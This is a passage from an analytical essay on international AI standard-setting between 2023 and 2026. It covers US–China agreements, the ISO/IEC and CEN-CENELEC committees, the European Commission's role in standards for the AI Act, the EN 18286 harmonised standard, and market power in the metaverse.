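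This helps to explain how widely the standard has spread. India has adopted it as a national standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and SIST's *Information technology* (2026), an entry in the Slovenian standards catalogue, lists a European edition. But the same openness limits what the standard can do for human rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that a certificate shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

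Roberts and Ziosi think standards bodies are best suited to setting procedures and management practices for well-established problems. They recommend that these bodies concentrate on that work and leave detailed technical specifications to faster-moving organisations such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes.

It is harder to leave difficult questions open when a standard has to support a law, because somebody must then decide what counts as adequate protection against discrimination. *European standardization in flux* finds that the European Commission took the exceptional step of joining the discussions of the working groups drafting standards for the AI Act, especially on difficult questions of fundamental rights.

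## Cooperation and rivalry over AI rules, 2023 to 2026

Von Ingersleben-Seip's explanation implies that after 2023 governments would keep struggling to agree on ethical rules, while experts from rival countries would keep writing technical standards together. This has mostly happened, although governments signed more joint texts than one might expect from her argument.

### What governments agreed to

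| Text or talks | United States | China | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Statement on the risks of the most capable AI models |
| UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it | Non-binding resolution that refers to human rights |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Co-sponsored it | Proposed it | Non-binding resolution, mainly on help for poorer countries |
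| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI |
| US–China talks, September and November 2026 | Took part | Took part | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they promised to study the risks together. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, so no signatory had to change its laws.

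The American resolution at the UN comes closest to a shared ethical standard. It calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot be used in compliance with human rights law, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. But it doesn't name any such systems, excludes military uses and provides no way to check compliance. A government that uses facial recognition to track its critics can support the resolution and claim that its system complies.

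The Paris statement was no more demanding, yet the United States refused to sign it. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain also refused to sign, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

The American refusal is hard to explain with the 2023 account. Less than a year earlier, the US government had proposed a UN resolution with similar aims, and the issue had hardly changed by the time a new president took office. One could reply that the new administration saw different payoffs and was therefore playing a different game, but that reply would fit any outcome unless someone can measure the payoffs in advance.

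American membership of UNESCO has followed a similar course. The United States rejoined in July 2023, which closed the gap in the Recommendation on AI ethics that Büthe and colleagues had pointed out. Two years later it announced it would leave again at the end of December 2026. Its stated reasons included UNESCO's social and cultural programmes and its admission of Palestine, so this departure, like the previous one, is poor evidence of American views on AI ethics.

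After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would be a fairly substantial ethical rule, but Voice of America (2026) did not find it in any written statement released after the talks.

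An incident channel is easier to agree on than an ethical rule because both sides gain from avoiding a misunderstanding, whatever they think about privacy or fairness. That makes it more like the experts' coordination game than the governments' dispute over facial recognition. This suggests that agreement depends at least as much on the issue as on who is negotiating.

### Americans and Chinese in the same committee

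Both countries were still members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international AI committee, in November 2025. By then it had 51 participating and 26 observing members, according to *European standardization in flux*, an article by Orla Hennessy and Daniel Mügge. In December 2020 it had 31 and 16. The committee had 82 standards published or in progress.

Hennessy and Mügge also describe a contrast within American policy that fits von Ingersleben-Seip's argument well. The Trump administration slowed or withdrew from international AI initiatives, but the United States remained committed to technical standardisation through its national standards body and a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

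Shared membership is only modest evidence of cooperation, because both countries have competitive reasons to attend. The United States aims to lead in standards, and the Chinese government wants to make rules rather than follow them. The committee's output doesn't prove cooperation either, because with 51 participating members, a draft could pass under the voting rules even if the American and Chinese bodies both voted against it. Still, neither country has left the committee, and their rivalry hasn't stopped its work.

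### Settled problems and the frontier

This cooperation does little for safety unless the resulting standards reduce the risks of AI. Roberts and Ziosi examined how far standards can reduce those risks by studying one difficult case, fairness in large language models. They chose fairness because it was a relatively mature policy issue that the newest models had made more complicated.

Roberts and Ziosi picked their 50 interviewees to be as varied as possible. Some draft standards in traditional bodies, some work for competing organisations, and others use the standards in government or business. The outsiders were important because insiders have a stake in the answer. One interviewee joked that some insiders see every problem as a nail for ISO to hit. Interviews were a sensible method because little public information exists about who drafts standards, and there is no public dataset on who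 adopts them. A sample like this is good for finding problems but can't show how common they are, and Roberts and Ziosi don't claim that their case represents every AI issue.

The interviewees worried about speed as well as low adoption, conflicts over values and unequal participation. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A 36-month project that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT would have ended in November 2025, long after the models it was written for had become outdated. Attempts to include more people have sometimes slowed the process further, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

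Language models are also harder to standardise than older systems. If a program only accepts or rejects job applicants, an auditor can compare the acceptance rates of men and women. A language model produces text for thousands of purposes, so an auditor has no single rate to compare. Its developer may also update it so often that a certificate is soon out of date.

Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses, one of which is to let newer organisations replace the established bodies. This happened with the internet, where ISO's standards had little success and the Internet Engineering Task Force took over. They doubt that it would work for AI safety. Unlike the internet, AI products function without common standards, so their makers need outside pressure to adopt them. Established bodies can help supply that pressure because governments already rely on their standards, and certification schemes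 exist for those standards.

Another response is to use faster procedures. Roberts and Ziosi think these would weaken scrutiny and still be slower than those of industry consortia or government AI safety institutes.

They therefore prefer to divide the work, giving settled, "trailing-edge" matters to established bodies and "leading-edge" technical details to faster partners. For example, an ISO standard could require a company to test its model for bias and record the results, while MLCommons, an engineering consortium, could supply the test. If the test became outdated, MLCommons could replace it without reopening the standard.

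This seems the most practical of the three responses, but it leaves the newest and perhaps most dangerous problems to organisations that act quickly partly because fewer people have to agree. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the consortia they mention, is an association of AI companies. Government institutes depend on whoever is in power. In 2025, for example, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roberts and Ziosi also found that the institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak, so an important part of the partnership was still missing.

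### How the European Commission steers the experts

The EU couldn't wait for such partnerships, because companies need standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge ask how the European Commission keeps control of the private bodies that write those standards. Mügge leads the Amsterdam project that von Ingersleben-Seip worked on.

They compare three cases: CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together on AI; ETSI, the European body for telecommunications; and ISO and IEC. They read more than 50 documents and interviewed ten people between October 2024 and March 2025. The interviews were off the record, so other researchers can't check everything in the study.

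The Commission has the most influence over the European bodies. Only they may develop harmonised standards, and the Commission helps to fund the work and can refuse to cite the results in the Official Journal. It can also punish them, as when it gave ETSI only a secondary role in its request for AI standards after complaining that some multinationals had gathered too many votes, especially there. ISO and IEC would survive without EU recognition, so the Commission relies mostly on persuasion with them.

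The AI Act has drawn the European Commission much further into standard-setting than usual. Replying to an inquiry in February 2026, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. They advise on the law but have no vote. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft harmonised standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also decided to assess the finished standards itself rather than leave this to outside consultants.

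The most serious dispute began in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC paused JTC 21's normal consensus process for six badly delayed drafts. A small group would finish the drafts before the regular working groups saw them again. National bodies, including the American one and some European ones, expressed concern. JTC 21 shares some experts with the international committee, SC 42, and about 20 SC 42 projects contribute to the European programme, so a shortcut in Europe can disrupt work that SC 42 has already negotiated.

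Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented, and consider them exceptional interference if they resulted from pressure by the European Commission. The Commission has since confirmed that it urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, but maintains that it has no power to interfere in technical content. Its push for speed doesn't prove that it chose the measures. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that November, the Commission pressed again for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

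For von Ingersleben-Seip's account, the dispute suggests that cooperation between experts is more fragile once their standards have to support a law.

### The first harmonised standard

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary international standard for AI management systems, was unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system, because the standard and the law rest on fundamentally different concepts of risk. Organisations using the standard are expected to consider effects on individuals and society, but European standard-setters told Hennessy and Mügge that it treats risk as an operational matter, while the Act is about harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standard also applies to organisations, while the Act applies to products. The standard's flexibility helps American and Chinese experts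 to accept the same text, but it also made the standard less useful to European lawmakers.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a European standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. If a company that sells CV-sorting software follows EN 18286, its quality management is now presumed to comply with the law. But the presumption doesn't cover the software's accuracy or any bias in its rankings.

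The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and by November 2025 JTC 21 planned 31 harmonised standards. In February, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reported that work had sped up that winter. But in July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) still described EN 18286 as one of the first parts of a larger set. Companies have some time, because the high-risk rules don't begin to apply until December 2027.

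If the remaining standards are late, the Commission could issue guidance, but in February it had no plans to write a binding substitute for them. Voluntary codes are another quick option for some parts of the Act. More than 180 organisations had signed one on the transparency rules by the time those rules took effect in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

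Writing the standards faster wouldn't address the complaint that the public can't see who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, took this complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission replied that it didn't know who employed the experts. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. Even if the survey is representative, it doesn't show who has the time to draft and argue. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she called for more openness.

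### The metaverse and the power of large firms

Large companies can also make shared standards irrelevant by building closed systems. In *A Tale of Two Metaverses* (2025), von Ingersleben-Seip studies this problem in the metaverse, which she defines, following the writer Matthew Ball, as a vast network of compatible 3D worlds where people keep their identity and possessions as they move between them. No such network exists yet. Most virtual worlds are separate, and users usually can't take what they buy in one to another.

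Von Ingersleben-Seip compared American, Chinese and EU policies from 2012 to 2025. She then used company reports, industry research and news articles to find out which firms lead in each layer of the metaverse, from games and apps to cloud computing and payments. Her supplementary *Table of Sources for Country Case Studies* lists 25 items: 11 for China, eight for the EU and six for the United States. The evidence is uneven, partly because language limitations led her to rely heavily on English-language sources for China. Six of the 11 items for China are analyses or reports by outsiders. The US government had no metaverse policy, so the American documents deal with subjects such as AI, chips and supply chains.

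Von Ingersleben-Seip finds that the United States left the metaverse to its companies but helped them indirectly by supporting chipmaking, broadband and cloud computing. The Chinese government published a three-year plan in 2023 that emphasised industrial uses and called for three to five clusters of companies. It also wanted to keep political control. In 2020, China banned the game *Animal Crossing* after Hong Kong activists made protest art in it.

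The European Commission's 2023 strategy called for open and compatible virtual worlds that respect digital rights, with global standards that "will not be dominated by a few big players". Instead, von Ingersleben-Seip finds two closed systems, a consumer one that American companies dominate and an industrial one that Chinese companies dominate. European firms such as the games company Ubisoft depend on American cloud services. Europe's position may be even weaker than she suggests, because she counts the games platform Steam as British although its owner, Valve, is American.

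The article's main contribution is its account of how market power spreads from one technology to the next. A platform with many users attracts more, and their data helps improve its services. Its owner can afford to copy or buy a promising rival, and may also own the cloud servers, headsets, app stores and login systems that smaller companies need. For instance, a start-up that designs virtual showrooms might have to rent servers from Amazon and sell through Meta's headset store, while both companies promote products that compete with its own.

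These findings are about virtual worlds, and similar claims about AI would need their own evidence. But they point to a limit of the coordination game, in which both sides lose if they choose different standards. A dominant platform may gain from being incompatible, because users who leave would lose their contacts and purchases. Its experts could take part in a standards committee even if the company has little reason to adopt the resulting standard.

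Von Ingersleben-Seip still sees hope in shared standards, provided that many kinds of participants help to write them. She describes standard-setting for the metaverse as "largely dormant right now", but her source for this dates from 2022. She also reports that China is developing a system of metaverse standards and that Chinese companies take part in the Metaverse Standards Forum, an industry group. Europe's greater difficulty may be getting a standard adopted. It has no platform large enough to spread an open standard by using it, so it would probably need a law or major customers to make American and Chinese companies follow one.
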